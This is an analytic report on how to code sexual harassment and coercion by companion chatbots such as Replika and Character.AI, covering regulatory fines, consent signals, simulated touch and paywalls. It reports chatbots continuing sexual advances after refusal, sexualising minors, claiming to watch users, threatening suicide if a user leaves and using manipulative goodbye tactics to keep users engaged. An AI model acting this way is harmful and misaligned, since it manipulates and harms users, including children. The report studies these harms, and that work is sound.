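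On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended the order on six conditions. Most concerned privacy information, users' data rights and keeping out minors. One, closer to the complaints about harassment, required a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies so that the chatbot would not repeat them. Luka told the authority in July that it had built this function and would activate it when the service returned to Italy.

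The case ended in a €5 million fine, which the Garante announced in May 2025 in a press statement, *AI* (2025). The authority found that in February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for using personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no way to check users' ages. The age checks that Luka later introduced were still deficient. The authority also opened a new inquiry into the data behind Replika's model. *AI*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), lists the provisions of the EU's data protection regulation that Luka infringed.

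Luka's fine is not final, as the Garante's website still described an appeal as pending in May 2026. A recent ruling may encourage the company. In March 2026 the Court of Rome upheld OpenAI's appeal against a Garante decision, according to the notice that has temporarily replaced that decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine* (2026) reports that the judgment rested almost entirely on one procedural point, with implications for cases that cross European borders. Luka told the Garante in 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, so it might raise a similar objection about which authority should act. The OpenAI ruling does not decide whether the findings about Replika were correct.

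The Garante has since fined another companion company, Character.AI's operator, €158,000, about a thirtieth of Luka's penalty, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency report from July 2026. The violations again concerned data protection, including weak safeguards for minors.

In the United States, the public actions against Luka have been accusations and warnings. In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate the company. They allege that Luka's marketing and product design are deceptive and that its advertising targets vulnerable people (Tech Justice Law Project, *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, 2025). The complaint, which Chow (2025) reported for Time in *AI App Replika Accused of Deceptive Marketing*, does not establish a violation.

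That August, the attorneys general of 44 jurisdictions told AI companies in a letter that they would use all their authority to protect children from exploitation by predatory AI products. The letter, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), lists "Luka Inc." and "Replika" as separate recipients at different San Francisco addresses, although Replika is Luka's product.

Lawsuits over deaths have not filled the gap. In August 2026, the law firm Morgan & Morgan acknowledged on a page seeking clients, *Replika Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026), that there did not appear to be a widely reported suit blaming Replika for a child's suicide. The admission is more credible because the firm has an interest in finding such cases, but it does not cover other kinds of claim.

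The Garante could hold Luka responsible without deciding whether a chatbot can harass anyone, because data protection law applies to the company that controls the data. That law offers little to an adult in Maya's position, since better age checks and a clearer privacy policy would not have stopped Sam's message. A working way to flag the message might, however, have prevented the next one.

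## Unwanted sexual attention: refusal, consent settings and simulated touch

Maya had told Sam that she only wanted someone to talk to, so his advance was easy to classify. Many reported advances are harder to classify because the user said nothing beforehand, chose a romantic companion, or is objecting to a touch that happened only in words. The category covers only attention the user does not want, but its definition does not specify how a coder can tell.

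### The seven questions applied to a chatbot

The SEQ-W has seven questions on unwanted sexual attention. Three apply to a chatbot with little change, three require a body, and one only repeats the category's name.

| Behaviour in the SEQ-W | Does it carry over? | Nearest chatbot behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to discuss sex | Yes | Turning an ordinary conversation towards sex |
| Unwanted sexual attention | No, because it describes no particular act | None |
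| Staring or leering | Only in words | Narrating a stare, or claiming to watch the user |
| Attempts to establish a sexual relationship | Yes | Pressing for romance with a user who wants a friend |
| Repeated requests for drinks or dinner despite rejection | Yes, with a different request | Asking again for sex, romance or a photo after a refusal |
| Touching that causes discomfort | Only in words | Narrating a hug, a kiss or a hand on the user's arm |
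| Attempts to stroke or fondle | Only in words | Narrating sexual touching |

For attempts to discuss sex, the coder has to check who raised the subject. If a user asks a companion for advice about sex, a frank answer is not an advance.

Attempts to start a relationship are harder to classify, because the user may want one eventually. A Reddit user quoted in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* complimented a character once, and she immediately proposed. The user wanted a bot that would fall in love, "but not right away". The proposal was unwanted at that point, but it falls outside the category because the user was complaining about the pace of the story and did not seem offended.

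The question about repeated requests is the easiest to adapt because a chatbot, though it cannot go to dinner, can keep asking for something else. It is also the only one of the seven shortened questions that mentions a rejection, so the others can apply to a first advance.

In the utility company data, the two questions about touching were the most weakly related to the category, with factor loadings of .72 and .78. The other five ranged from .83 to .98, with repeated requests the highest. Leaving out touch would therefore remove the two least typical behaviours, at least among the women in that sample. These are also the most intrusive behaviours, which Fitzgerald and colleagues deliberately placed late in the questionnaire.

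### Signals that an advance is unwelcome

Installing a companion app is not an invitation to send sexual messages. Namvarpour and colleagues reproduce Facebook advertisements from the summer of 2024 that promoted flirting, role-play and provocative selfies with Replika. But Replika was also marketed as "a companion who cares", and a user who had seen only that description had little reason to expect sexual advances.

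Choosing a particular character is stronger evidence of what a user welcomes. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, 63 percent of the popular Character.AI descriptions set up an intimate relationship with the user, and only 5 percent set up a clearly non-intimate one. Someone who opens a chat with a character described as a flirtatious boyfriend has invited flirting, though not every sexual act that might follow.

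In a review, the user's complaint is good evidence that the advance was unwelcome, and the user's earlier signals show whether the app had notice of this. A chat log usually contains no later complaint, so the signals may be the only evidence of what the user wanted.

The following order ranks them by how directly each one rejects an advance.

| Rank | Signal | What it shows | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
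| 1 | A stop command | The user wants the behaviour to end and not resume | In role-play, the word may belong to the story |
| 2 | An explicit no | The user rejects this advance | It may leave a later advance open, and it too may belong to the story |
| 3 | A non-romantic setting, such as "brother" | The user chose a relationship without romance | The free "friend" setting may not reflect a choice |
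| 4 | A stated purpose, such as wanting only friendship | The user described the relationship they wanted | People change their minds |
| 5 | A downvote | The user disliked the message | The objection may be to its style or accuracy |
| 6 | Silence | Very little | The user may be upset, bored or busy |

The order assumes that the user gives each kind of signal only once. One reviewer complained that Replika kept trying to start a relationship "regardless of how often I downvote". Those repeated downvotes were a much clearer signal than a single click. A coder can treat downvotes as a refusal if the user downvoted every romantic message in the log and no others.

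Role-play makes even the strongest signals less reliable because a character can say "no" in a scene that the user wants to continue. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend safewords, which would separate the user's own refusal from the character's. They also suggest showing the user's comfort on a traffic-light display and letting the user set limits at the start. Without such features, the coder has to look for signs that the user has left the story, such as a complaint about the chatbot's writing or a message outside the narrated action. If there are none, it is better to label the case "uncertain" than to guess.

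### A brother, a paid partner and the first five minutes

One reviewer chose the "brother" option so that Replika "wouldn't hit on me", but it did anyway. This is unwanted sexual attention, and the reviewer had set the limit through an option that software can read far more reliably than a remark in conversation. A coder should record the breached setting but not a refusal, because the review does not mention one.

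The reviewer who paid $5 for the "Romantic Partner" setting is a harder case, because this person wanted romance but then reported that Replika "assaults using asterisk roleplay". If the purchase counted as consent to anything sexual, a coder would have to dismiss the complaint.

Namvarpour and colleagues take the standard of affirmative consent from feminist writing on sexual violence. It requires consent to be voluntary, informed, specific, revertible (the person can withdraw it) and unburdensome (giving or withholding it should not be made difficult), so the absence of a refusal is not enough. The buyer may have paid the $5 for romance voluntarily, but the purchase was not specific consent to a simulated assault, and nothing in the review suggests that the buyer knew one was likely. The complaint therefore belongs under unwanted sexual attention.

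As a coding rule, however, affirmative consent would classify too much as harassment. A companion that narrates an unrequested kiss has not obtained specific consent, but if the user is delighted, the kiss is not harassment under the appraisal definition. Affirmative consent works better as a standard for designers, who have to decide what the app should do before anyone knows how the user will react. The regular check-ins that Namvarpour and colleagues propose would still need limits, because a companion that asks a user on the "brother" setting every evening whether they would now like a kiss is making repeated requests despite rejection.

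In another review, Replika "started being sexual" within five minutes of the first conversation. The reviewer doesn't mention a setting or a refusal, and may not have had time to choose a setting or refuse. Silence from such a new user cannot count as welcoming the advance. The complaint shows that the advance was unwanted, so it fits the category, but a coder should mark it as a first advance with no recorded signal from the user.

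### Persistence after refusal

A first advance may be a misjudgement, but an advance after a refusal shows the user that refusing does not work. Coders should therefore record whether each advance was the first or a repeat, and whether the user had refused before the repeat. The Replika study's code for persistence does not distinguish repeats that followed a refusal from those that did not.

Lost memory can explain some repeated advances. One reviewer had told Replika about having a boyfriend and wanting only friendship, but on the second day it "attempted to speak dirty". According to Luka, the model based its replies on the latest messages, so it may have generated the advance without the information the reviewer had given it. A human colleague who made the same advance a day after being told this would almost certainly remember the conversation.

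Forgetting is a poor explanation for a chatbot continuing after a user has only just refused. One woman interviewed by Chen and Hiniker was role-playing dinner when her companion said that she looked "delicious" and that he could not control himself. She told him to stop. He apologised, then began again. Another woman's companion answered her objections by saying that their relationship "had already reached that stage". In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a user told a chatbot to stop and it replied that it would continue. All three chatbots replied to the objection, so the refusal must have been in the text the model was processing.

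Training is a more likely cause in these cases. A model that has learned from romantic fiction may reproduce scenes in which one character's resistance leads to sex. One Reddit user in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* guessed that bots had learned from fan fiction about "dubious consent". User ratings could reinforce the pattern. The character's description could also reinforce it, because a trait such as "obsessive" may keep influencing replies after the user objects. Eighteen percent of the popular characters in that study had descriptions of unhealthy attachment.

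Some companions do remember earlier conversations. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study said that her companion would suddenly mention small details from much earlier conversations, which made her feel that he cared. If an app can store details such as a user's hobbies, it could also store a refusal.

The code "persistence after refusal" should apply whatever the cause, because the user has still refused and received another advance, and a short review rarely contains enough information to identify the cause. The company also decides how much of a conversation the model receives and whether to store refusals as settings. But the code should not imply that the chatbot knew what it was doing. Continuing after a "no" is evidence of intent in a person, whereas in a chatbot it is evidence of a design failure, and of the company's tolerance if the company knew about the pattern and did nothing.

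If the coder can tell the cause from the log, they can note it, because different causes need different remedies. Better memory might have prevented the advance on the second day, but it would not have helped the woman whose companion apologised.

Tests based on a single reply cannot detect persistence. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had ten language models play companions in simulated conversations with another model that played the user. On average, the companion behaved harmfully in 9.8 percent of conversations with one reply and 28.1 percent of those with seven. In 84 percent of the harmful seven-reply conversations, the companion's first reply was harmless.

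These figures cover 13 kinds of harm, and the simulated user was deliberately pushing for them, so they are not rates of sexual harassment. The increase also does not show that companions become less safe as a conversation continues, since more replies give them more chances to fail. If every reply had an independent 9.8 percent chance of being harmful, the expected figure after seven would be about 51 percent:

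1 − (1 − 0.098)⁷ ≈ 0.51

The actual figure was well below this, probably in part because failures were concentrated in certain models and scenarios. The experiment is still good evidence that evaluators need to read whole conversations.

### Why welcomeness is the wrong test for minors

The appraisal definition excludes sexual messages that an adult user enjoys. The same rule would also exclude sexual role-play with a 13-year-old who seemed enthusiastic. A child's eager replies do not excuse an adult who sends sexual messages, and they should not excuse an app's messages either. Children may not understand what they are agreeing to or how to withdraw, so their apparent consent is neither informed nor reliably voluntary.

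Sexual content involving minors therefore needs a separate code, which applies whether or not the child welcomed it. If the child objected, the coder can also add the code for unwanted sexual attention. Liao and colleagues' category of sexual misconduct similarly includes sexual conversations involving minors, whether or not the conversations were unwanted.

Some reported cases would receive both labels. A Replika reviewer who described themselves as an elementary school student found it "gross" that the chatbot flirted and called them a couple. Another wrote that it kept sexualising them in role-play after they mentioned being a minor. A user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* also described sexual language and unwanted contact with their character continuing after they disclosed being underage. The disclosure matters for the company's responsibility because the app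 had then been told the user was underage, but it does not determine whether the content was acceptable.

The code should cover sexual content without treating all romance as sexual. One user in the same study said that practising romantic conversations gave them the confidence to tell a crush about their feelings. Another recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material, which is narrower than removing access.

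Coders will often not know a user's age. The teen study used a language model to identify posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, based on clues such as references to parents and exams. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95 percent of the posts the model labelled as teenage were correctly labelled, but it found only 74 percent of the teenage posts. When no age is stated, a coder should therefore record it as unknown rather than assume the user is an adult.

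Of the popular Character.AI descriptions that gave an age, 21 percent included a character aged 13 to 17. An adult's sexual role-play with such a character raises serious concerns, but it is not evidence that the app sent sexual content to a child.

### Touch without a body

Narrated touch can be welcome. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study shared a message in which his ChatGPT companion "wraps you in a long, warm hug", and participants said such descriptions made them feel closer to their companions. The same sentence could upset a user who had just told the character to keep away.

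In role-play, a chatbot can write that it has already taken hold of the user's character, which completes the touch within the story. The user can write an escape or, in some apps, edit the message, but only after reading it, whereas a woman at work can step back before a colleague's hand reaches her.

The closest research on touching without physical contact comes from virtual reality. *Touching at a Distance* quotes Jordan Belamire's account of playing the multiplayer game *QuiVr*. Another player's floating hand began to rub her virtual chest. She told him to stop, but he chased her and then rubbed her virtual crotch. Belamire wrote that the groping felt "just as real" as a steep drop that had seemed real to her earlier in the game. Her husband and brother-in-law, who were watching on an ordinary screen, laughed at first.

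Their laughter suggests that a flat screen removes much of the effect, though they also weren't the target. A headset replaces the user's view of their own body with a virtual one. According to *From Virtual Rape to Meta-rape* (McGlynn and Rigotti, 2025), users commonly come to see an avatar as a second self, and some report a "phantom touch" even without gloves or suits that produce physical sensations. *HarassGuard* (2026), a paper on a system for detecting harassment in virtual reality, links this sense of embodiment to harassment that feels more realistic and distressing.

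*Heterosexual, gay, and lesbian people's reactivity to virtual caresses* (Fusaro, Lisi and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on whether people feel a touch they only see. Participants wore a headset and watched another avatar caress a virtual body in the same position as their own. Although nothing touched them, heterosexual participants rated the feeling of touch at about 40 on average, which the researchers likened to a 4 on a ten-point scale, and gay and lesbian participants rated it at about 49. People who felt more strongly that the virtual body was theirs also reported more touch, with correlations of .46 and .56 in the two groups.

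The ratings should not be taken too literally. Participants also gave about 30 to control questions about owning the virtual body, so part of the 40 may reflect a general willingness to agree. They had also volunteered to watch the caresses. Still, the correlations suggest that phantom touch depends on seeing a body that feels like one's own, which a text message does not provide.

People can nevertheless regard words alone as a sexual violation. In 1993, a player in LambdaMOO, a virtual world made entirely of text, used a "voodoo doll" to force sex acts on other players' characters. The Thomson Reuters Foundation describes this as the first documented allegation of online sexual assault. The incident resembles chatbot role-play more closely than the *QuiVr* incident does because someone else's sentences controlled the user's character, although in LambdaMOO a person chose to write them.

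### Physical, verbal or a code of its own

Coding narrated touch as physical has the advantage of matching what the words describe. A category for remarks seems too mild when a user writes that Replika "assaults" them. Coding it as physical would also let researchers keep using the two SEQ-W questions about touching.

However, the label would mislead anyone comparing the results with workplace surveys. Physical contact carries risks of injury and further force that text does not. It also has particular legal weight. Although most hostile environment claims require a pattern, Fitzgerald and colleagues quote the EEOC's view that "a single unwelcome physical advance" can seriously poison a working environment.

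Lawyers disagree about touch even in virtual reality. McGlynn and Rigotti argue that existing criminal law could apply to some assaults on avatars. Alice Trotter, a lawyer at Kingsley Napley, told the technology news site TNW (2024) that sexual assault and rape offences require a form of physical touching. Both positions concern people who act through avatars, so a coder who calls a chatbot's sentence "physical" would be going further than either.

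Coding simulated touch as verbal accurately describes the medium, but it groups "you look delicious" with a scene in which the chatbot holds the user's character down. The difference matters to users, and a reader can identify it from the text without knowing what the user physically felt.

A separate code for simulated touch preserves that difference. Research on virtual reality offers a partial precedent. *Beyond Harassment* (2026), a survey of people with disabilities, lists sexual and physical harassment as separate types and asks whether an incident caused phantom sensations. A virtual grope fits both definitions, since sexual harassment includes "sexually suggestive actions" and physical harassment includes "unwanted physical interactions". This overlap isn't a problem if respondents can choose both types.

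For chatbots, simulated touch works best as an additional label within unwanted sexual attention. It should apply when the chatbot narrates sexual or romantic contact with the user or the user's character as something that is happening. Three reported cases show where the line falls:

- The "asterisk roleplay" assault qualifies because the chatbot narrated the act.
- Replika told another reviewer, who had mentioned being in a relationship, that it would tie them up and have its way. This was an announcement of an act and not a narration of one, so it is verbal, though severe.
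- The character who got into a man's bed in Chen and Hiniker's study came physically close within the story. Without narrated contact, the label does not apply.

Coders would still need a separate severity code to distinguish a simulated rape from an unwanted hug. They should also record the medium, because Replika's augmented reality feature projects the character into the user's room, and a touch there may feel more like the one in *QuiVr* than a touch described in text does.

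### Claims to be watching

Staring and leering also require a body, or at least eyes. A chatbot can narrate a stare in role-play, and a coder can treat the stare as an ordinary advance if it is sexual and unwanted. Some chatbots have also claimed to see the actual user.

In addition to reports that the chatbot claimed to have recorded users, one Replika reviewer reported that "the person behind my AI" said he had watched them masturbate. Chang and colleagues found a few similar complaints on Reddit, including one about a bot that seemed to refer to private messages on the user's phone. Namvarpour and colleagues compare the camera claims to cyberstalking, although they think the model made the claims up.

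A Replika user who reads that someone has been watching them cannot tell whether this is true or how long it has gone on, whereas a person being stared at at work can at least see who is doing it. "Claimed surveillance" is a better label than "surveillance" because it describes what the chatbot wrote without implying that it is true.

Such a claim may also be unwanted sexual attention, depending on its content. A claim to have watched the user masturbate fits the category because it is sexual and resembles leering, but a claim to have recorded a video does not fit if the claim contains nothing sexual.

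## Sexual coercion without a job at stake

Fitzgerald and colleagues define sexual coercion as the extortion of sexual cooperation in return for job-related considerations. The definition has four parts:

1. The harasser demands sexual cooperation.
2. Cooperating brings a benefit, or refusing brings a penalty.
3. The harasser controls that benefit or penalty.
4. The benefit or penalty concerns the target's job.

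A supervisor who offers a promotion for sex meets all four, and a single offer is generally enough for a quid pro quo claim. So one message from a chatbot could, in principle, amount to sexual coercion.

### The five questions taken literally

The SEQ-W's five questions about coercion concern a supervisor or co-worker, so no reported chatbot case meets them as written. Most of the cases would not meet them even if the opening reference to a supervisor or co-worker were removed.

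| Behaviour in the SEQ-W | Nearest reported chatbot behaviour | What is missing besides the job |
|---|---|---|
| A subtle bribe | Offering a sexual picture to a user who subscribes | The user would pay with money, not sex |
| A subtle threat | Threatening suicide if the user leaves | The demand is to stay, not to have sex |
| Making good treatment depend on cooperation | Talking about sex before answering a question | Possibly nothing |
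| Making the target afraid of poor treatment if she does not cooperate | Making advances to a user who relies on the app for support | A threat to withdraw the support |
| Actual consequences for refusing | Repeating an advance after a refusal | A penalty other than the advance itself |

The shortened question about good treatment does not itself mention a job, which appears only in the opening words. Replacing "job" with "something the target values" would allow for any reward or loss that matters to a user, such as free messages, help with homework or the character's affection.

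That covers a lot, since people value most of what they pay for. The category remains usable only if coders still require a demand for sexual cooperation. With a chatbot, cooperation could mean writing sexual role-play or sending an intimate photo. Under this version, Sam would coerce Maya if he refused to discuss her bad day until she joined in a sexual scene.

A demand alone is not enough for sexual coercion. Namvarpour and colleagues quote a Replika reviewer who said that the character insisted on a photo and claimed to need it to "check" the reviewer's location. The reviewer mentioned no penalty for refusing and didn't say that the photo had to be sexual.

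### Definitions from research on couples

Researchers who study couples have defined this kind of pressure without reference to work. The Sexual Experiences Survey, which Koss and Oros first published in 1982, measures sexual victimisation and is separate from Fitzgerald's similarly named questionnaire. *Words Can Hurt* (2024), an article about the survey's latest revision, presents 11 questions about verbal pressure in six groups.

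| Group | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Positive pressure | 1 | Compliments, promises, "I love you" |
| Neutral pressure | 1 | Asking over and over, pleading, sighing |
| Negative pressure | 5 | Criticism, threats to the relationship, threats to reputation, displays of anger, threats of suicide |
| Pressure to use substances | 2 | Pushing alcohol or other drugs to lower someone's resistance |
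| Postural violence | 1 | Reminders of past violence |
| Threats to critical resources | 1 | Threatening access to money, housing, medication or children |

This list includes many more tactics than Fitzgerald's definition. It treats repeated asking as pressure even if the person offers or threatens nothing, whereas Fitzgerald would class persistence without a bribe or threat as unwanted sexual attention. Namvarpour and colleagues say that a chatbot can coerce through "persistent role-play", which is closer to the revised survey than to the 1995 article they cite.

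The verbal-pressure questions are narrower in another respect, because each one combines a tactic, a sexual act involving bodily contact and the absence of freely given permission. A woman who turns down a sexual bribe has experienced sexual coercion on the SEQ-W, but she would have nothing to report here because no sexual act followed. A chatbot cannot touch anyone, so these 11 questions exclude it, as the workplace questions do. The revised survey covers acts without contact, including some verbal sexual harassment, in a separate set of questions.

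Some of the researchers' wording choices are still useful for chatbots. EMERGE's *Sexual Experiences Survey*, which reproduces an earlier short form, lists "telling lies" as a tactic. The researchers dropped lies from the revision because the target may not recognise a lie at the time, and because the words can exert the same pressure whether or not they are true. They also left out making someone feel guilty, because they could not describe it without asking respondents to guess the other person's intent. A coder who follows these choices can record that a companion wrote "but I love you" after a refusal without deciding whether software can lie or feel love.

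The researchers avoided the word "coercion" because criminologists often use it to include physical force. They rejected "manipulation" because dictionaries define it as skilful, and some of the tactics are crude. Neither word has a settled meaning, so two coders could agree on what a chatbot did and still disagree about whether to call it coercion.

Research on sexting measures sexual coercion without bodily contact. *Consensual Sexting among College Students* adapted a 34-item scale of sexual coercion in couples to measure pressure to send explicit messages and pictures. The scale has three parts: withholding gifts or benefits, exploiting the partner's commitment, and threatening to turn to someone else. *The Detrimental Effect of Sexual Objectification on Targets’ and Perpetrators’ Sexual Satisfaction* gives examples from the original scale, such as a man hinting that his partner would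 have sex with him if she loved him. A companion chatbot could write the same hint, so the sexting scale is the best existing model for chatbot coercion.

A fourth instrument, a questionnaire on sexual coercion by Tamborra and her co-authors, is less suitable. They found seven factors in it, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Tracy Tamborra*. A coder could find one of these, relational threats and manipulation, in a chat log. Two others, hopelessness and helplessness, describe the victim's state, which is seldom clear from a log or short review.

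The survey and the couples scale both count pressure as sexual coercion only when its aim is to obtain sex. This excludes most of the chatbot behaviour that people have called coercive.

### Pictures for sale

Several reviewers called Replika a prostitute. One complained that it began, without a greeting, by trying to sell a $110 subscription "to view its nudes". The insult is accurate in one respect, because the app uses sexual content to get money from the user. It shows a blurred picture and asks for a subscription, whereas a manager who demands sex for a promotion is using the promotion to get sex.

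Namvarpour and colleagues count paywalls among the ways chatbots pressure users into explicit interactions. There is a case for this, because a subscriber is paying to take part in sexual or romantic conversation, so pushing someone to subscribe also pushes them towards sex. A lonely user may also feel that the character's affection stops until they pay, especially if the character has just claimed to miss them.

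Fitzgerald and colleagues could treat a bribe as an implied threat because an employee who refuses to sleep with her manager may lose a promotion she wanted. A user who ignores a chatbot's offer of a paid lingerie picture loses only the picture, and the reviewers who complained about these pictures had not asked for them or wanted them. If Luka had put ordinary friendship behind the same paywall, those users would have lost something they valued, but Luka would still have been asking for money rather than sex.

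Another Replika reviewer wanted to discuss a problem that was "somewhat sexual" and could not mention it without the premium plan. Namvarpour and colleagues attribute this to a crude keyword filter. The filter withheld support from someone who needed it, but the condition for getting that support was again a paid subscription.

The blurred pictures are better described as deceptive selling, which has a precedent in dating services. Chen and Hiniker describe how some dating services sent notifications such as "someone likes you" to persuade people to return or subscribe. The FTC treated this fake romantic interest as a way of misleading customers and sued Match Group, which became subject to a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures and simpler cancellation.

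Match's customers had joined a dating service, but many of Replika's reviewers wanted a friend. The label "deceptive selling" alone would leave out the sexual intrusion these reviewers complained about. Coders can record the unwanted sexual attention and the sales offer separately, as with Sam's message to Maya, without also coding sexual coercion.

A paywall would become coercive if the app gave access in return for sexual cooperation instead of charging for sexual content. For example, an app might give extra free messages to users who took part in sexual role-play, or lock a user's old conversations until they sent an intimate photo. None of the published complaints describes such an arrangement.

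### Help and support with conditions attached

The woman whose companion on the Chinese app Maoxiang said that their relationship "had already reached that stage" also came closest to describing an exchange of sexual content for help. She told Chen and Hiniker that when she asked the companion a question, he had to "indulge his sexual fantasies before he is willing to teach you anything".

If she had to play along to get an answer, the case has every part of sexual coercion except the job, because the companion demanded sexual talk, withheld help she wanted, and controlled whether she got it. If she only had to read through the companion's fantasies first, the companion delayed the answer but did not make it depend on her cooperation, and the case is unwanted sexual attention. Her account fits both readings, so a coder should mark it as possible coercion and look for the conversation.

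The stakes were low, since she could have asked a search engine instead. But Fitzgerald's definition sets no minimum value for the benefit, and one SEQ-W question concerns only a "subtle" bribe. A separate severity code can account for small stakes.

Withholding affection until the user agrees to sex would be a clearer case, and the couples scale describes this behavior. Chen and Hiniker report companions whose love seemed conditional, but those companions asked for time, care and reassurance. The Maoxiang companion kept asking the same woman whether she really loved him, and would not accept her answer when she swore that she did. The questioning was wearing and made her responsible for his apparent feelings, but he was not demanding sex.

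Namvarpour and colleagues make a different comparison with quid pro quo, arguing that for users who rely on Replika, continued use "comes at the cost of enduring inappropriate behavior".

Replika's sexual advances resemble a hostile environment more than quid pro quo. A woman who puts up with leering because she needs her salary is in a hostile environment. It becomes quid pro quo if her boss makes the salary depend on sex. None of the reviews that Namvarpour and colleagues quote says that Replika threatened to stop listening if the user refused an advance. They also compare Replika's behaviour to a hostile online environment, which is the more accurate parallel.

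The argument that companion chatbots can sexually coerce users is stronger if the condition can be unspoken. Fitzgerald and colleagues accept that a powerful supervisor's advances carry an implicit threat. If a chatbot turns every attempt to talk about anxiety into flirting, the user may conclude that they have to tolerate the flirting to be heard.

*Words Can Hurt* faced a similar problem with couples. People often agree to sex they do not want to please a partner or avoid tension, which psychologists call sexual compliance. The study tried to exclude such cases unless the partner had applied pressure, so it used the word "pressure" in every question. By the same rule, a user who tolerates flirting because the app is otherwise comforting has not been coerced, but one whose companion turns cold after each refusal may have been.

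### A threat of suicide

Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a 21-year-old woman, had a relationship with a Character.AI character that another user had created from a character in a book. He has a mental illness in the book, but she did not know the book, and at first he seemed to be a gentleman. When his possessiveness became too much and she wanted to break up, he wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself."

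The chatbot demanded that the user stay and threatened to kill himself if she left. She said this frightened her even though he was not a real person, and that she was now scared to try another AI relationship. The threat was explicit and, within the fiction, he could carry it out, but he did not ask for sex. The revised Sexual Experiences Survey includes threats of suicide only when someone makes them to obtain a sexual act.

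"Coercion" fits this episode well, but "sexual" does not, because a companion who had never mentioned sex could have made exactly the same threat. One could argue that the threat was sexual anyway, since the relationship was romantic and staying meant more of the same from a companion who had told her she looked "delicious" and began again after she told him to stop. But calling both cases sexual coercion would hide the difference between them.

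An invented danger can still be coercive, as when a robber threatens someone with an unloaded gun. Others might still prefer to call the message manipulation, because it played on her sympathy and nobody was going to die. The comparison with the robber is also weakened by the fact that she knew the character was fictional, whereas the robber's victim thinks the gun is loaded. Her fear came at least partly from the subject of suicide itself, which she called "triggering".

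It is also unclear how far the company was responsible for the threat. A model playing a mentally ill and possessive character might produce it even if the company never instructed the model to retain customers. One conversation is not enough to tell, but comparing many characters and apps can show whether chatbots commonly discourage users from leaving.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

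De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, made such a comparison with six of the most-downloaded companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They had GPT-4o play the user and say goodbye after four exchanges, for instance by writing that it was time to head out. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app.

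Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was manipulative. They agreed almost perfectly and analysed only the replies on which they agreed. The rates were 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI and 13.5 percent for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. Without Flourish the average was 37.4 percent. (The working paper's abstract gives 43 percent, but the counts for each app support the lower figure, and the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, a notice for a talk by De Freitas in August 2026, says "over one-third".)

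The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a purpose-built companion called Jessie, then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of the five tactics, and the participant could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Jessie's reply in the experiment | Average messages sent afterwards |
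|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | "I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 13% | Grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | – |
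| Neutral farewell | – | "Goodbye and take care." | 0.23 |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some replies must have contained more than one tactic. About 50 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps involved restraint.

Of the six tactics, the suicide threat most resembles emotional neglect, in which the chatbot implies that it will be hurt if the user leaves. Emotional neglect made up a fifth of the manipulative replies and appeared after only a few messages, so pressure to stay does not depend on a long romance or one disturbed character. The audit is good evidence that apps press users to stay, but it does not show how often they press users for sex, because none of the tactics involves a demand for sex and the researchers did not record whether the conversations were sexual.

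De Freitas and colleagues report that the tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large partly because people sent almost nothing after a neutral farewell. Much of the extra engagement was people resisting. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters the participant repeated that they were leaving. One participant answered the needy plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

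Curiosity and anger explained the additional messages, but enjoyment and guilt did not. The result for guilt may not apply to long relationships, because participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes and said goodbye because they were told to. A follow-up found no difference between conversations of five and 15 minutes, but it tested only the promise of "one more thing", so it cannot show how a plea would affect someone after months of attachment. However, one participant wrote on Reddit that the study reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

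In a separate experiment, the researchers had 1,137 adults read one of the replies and rate from 0 to 100 whether the company deserved to be sued. The average was 17 for a neutral reply, 31 for the plea of neediness and 37 for the grabbed arm. It was also 17 for "one more thing", the reply that exploited people's curiosity and had kept them talking longest.

Their ratings roughly follow the line between coercion and manipulation. Someone who reads a threat knows that the companion is pressuring them, while someone who follows up on a teasing remark may feel that staying was their own choice. According to the HBS AI Institute, people who notice the manipulative intent are less likely to continue out of curiosity. De Freitas and colleagues classify all the tactics as dark patterns, designs that steer people against their own interests, and connect them to an FTC definition based on impairing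 consumer autonomy. This consumer protection standard applies whether or not anything sexual has happened.

### Quarrels that use up free messages

A 23-year-old woman in Chen and Hiniker's study used Bimobimo, which gave her a limited number of free messages a day. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would angrily block her, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more.

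The boyfriend demanded an apology or some other effort to make up, and the app required payment. This is closer to extortion than the blurred picture was, because she paid to get back something she had lost. If a person had started those quarrels to charge for the reconciliation, it would be reasonable to call that coercion.

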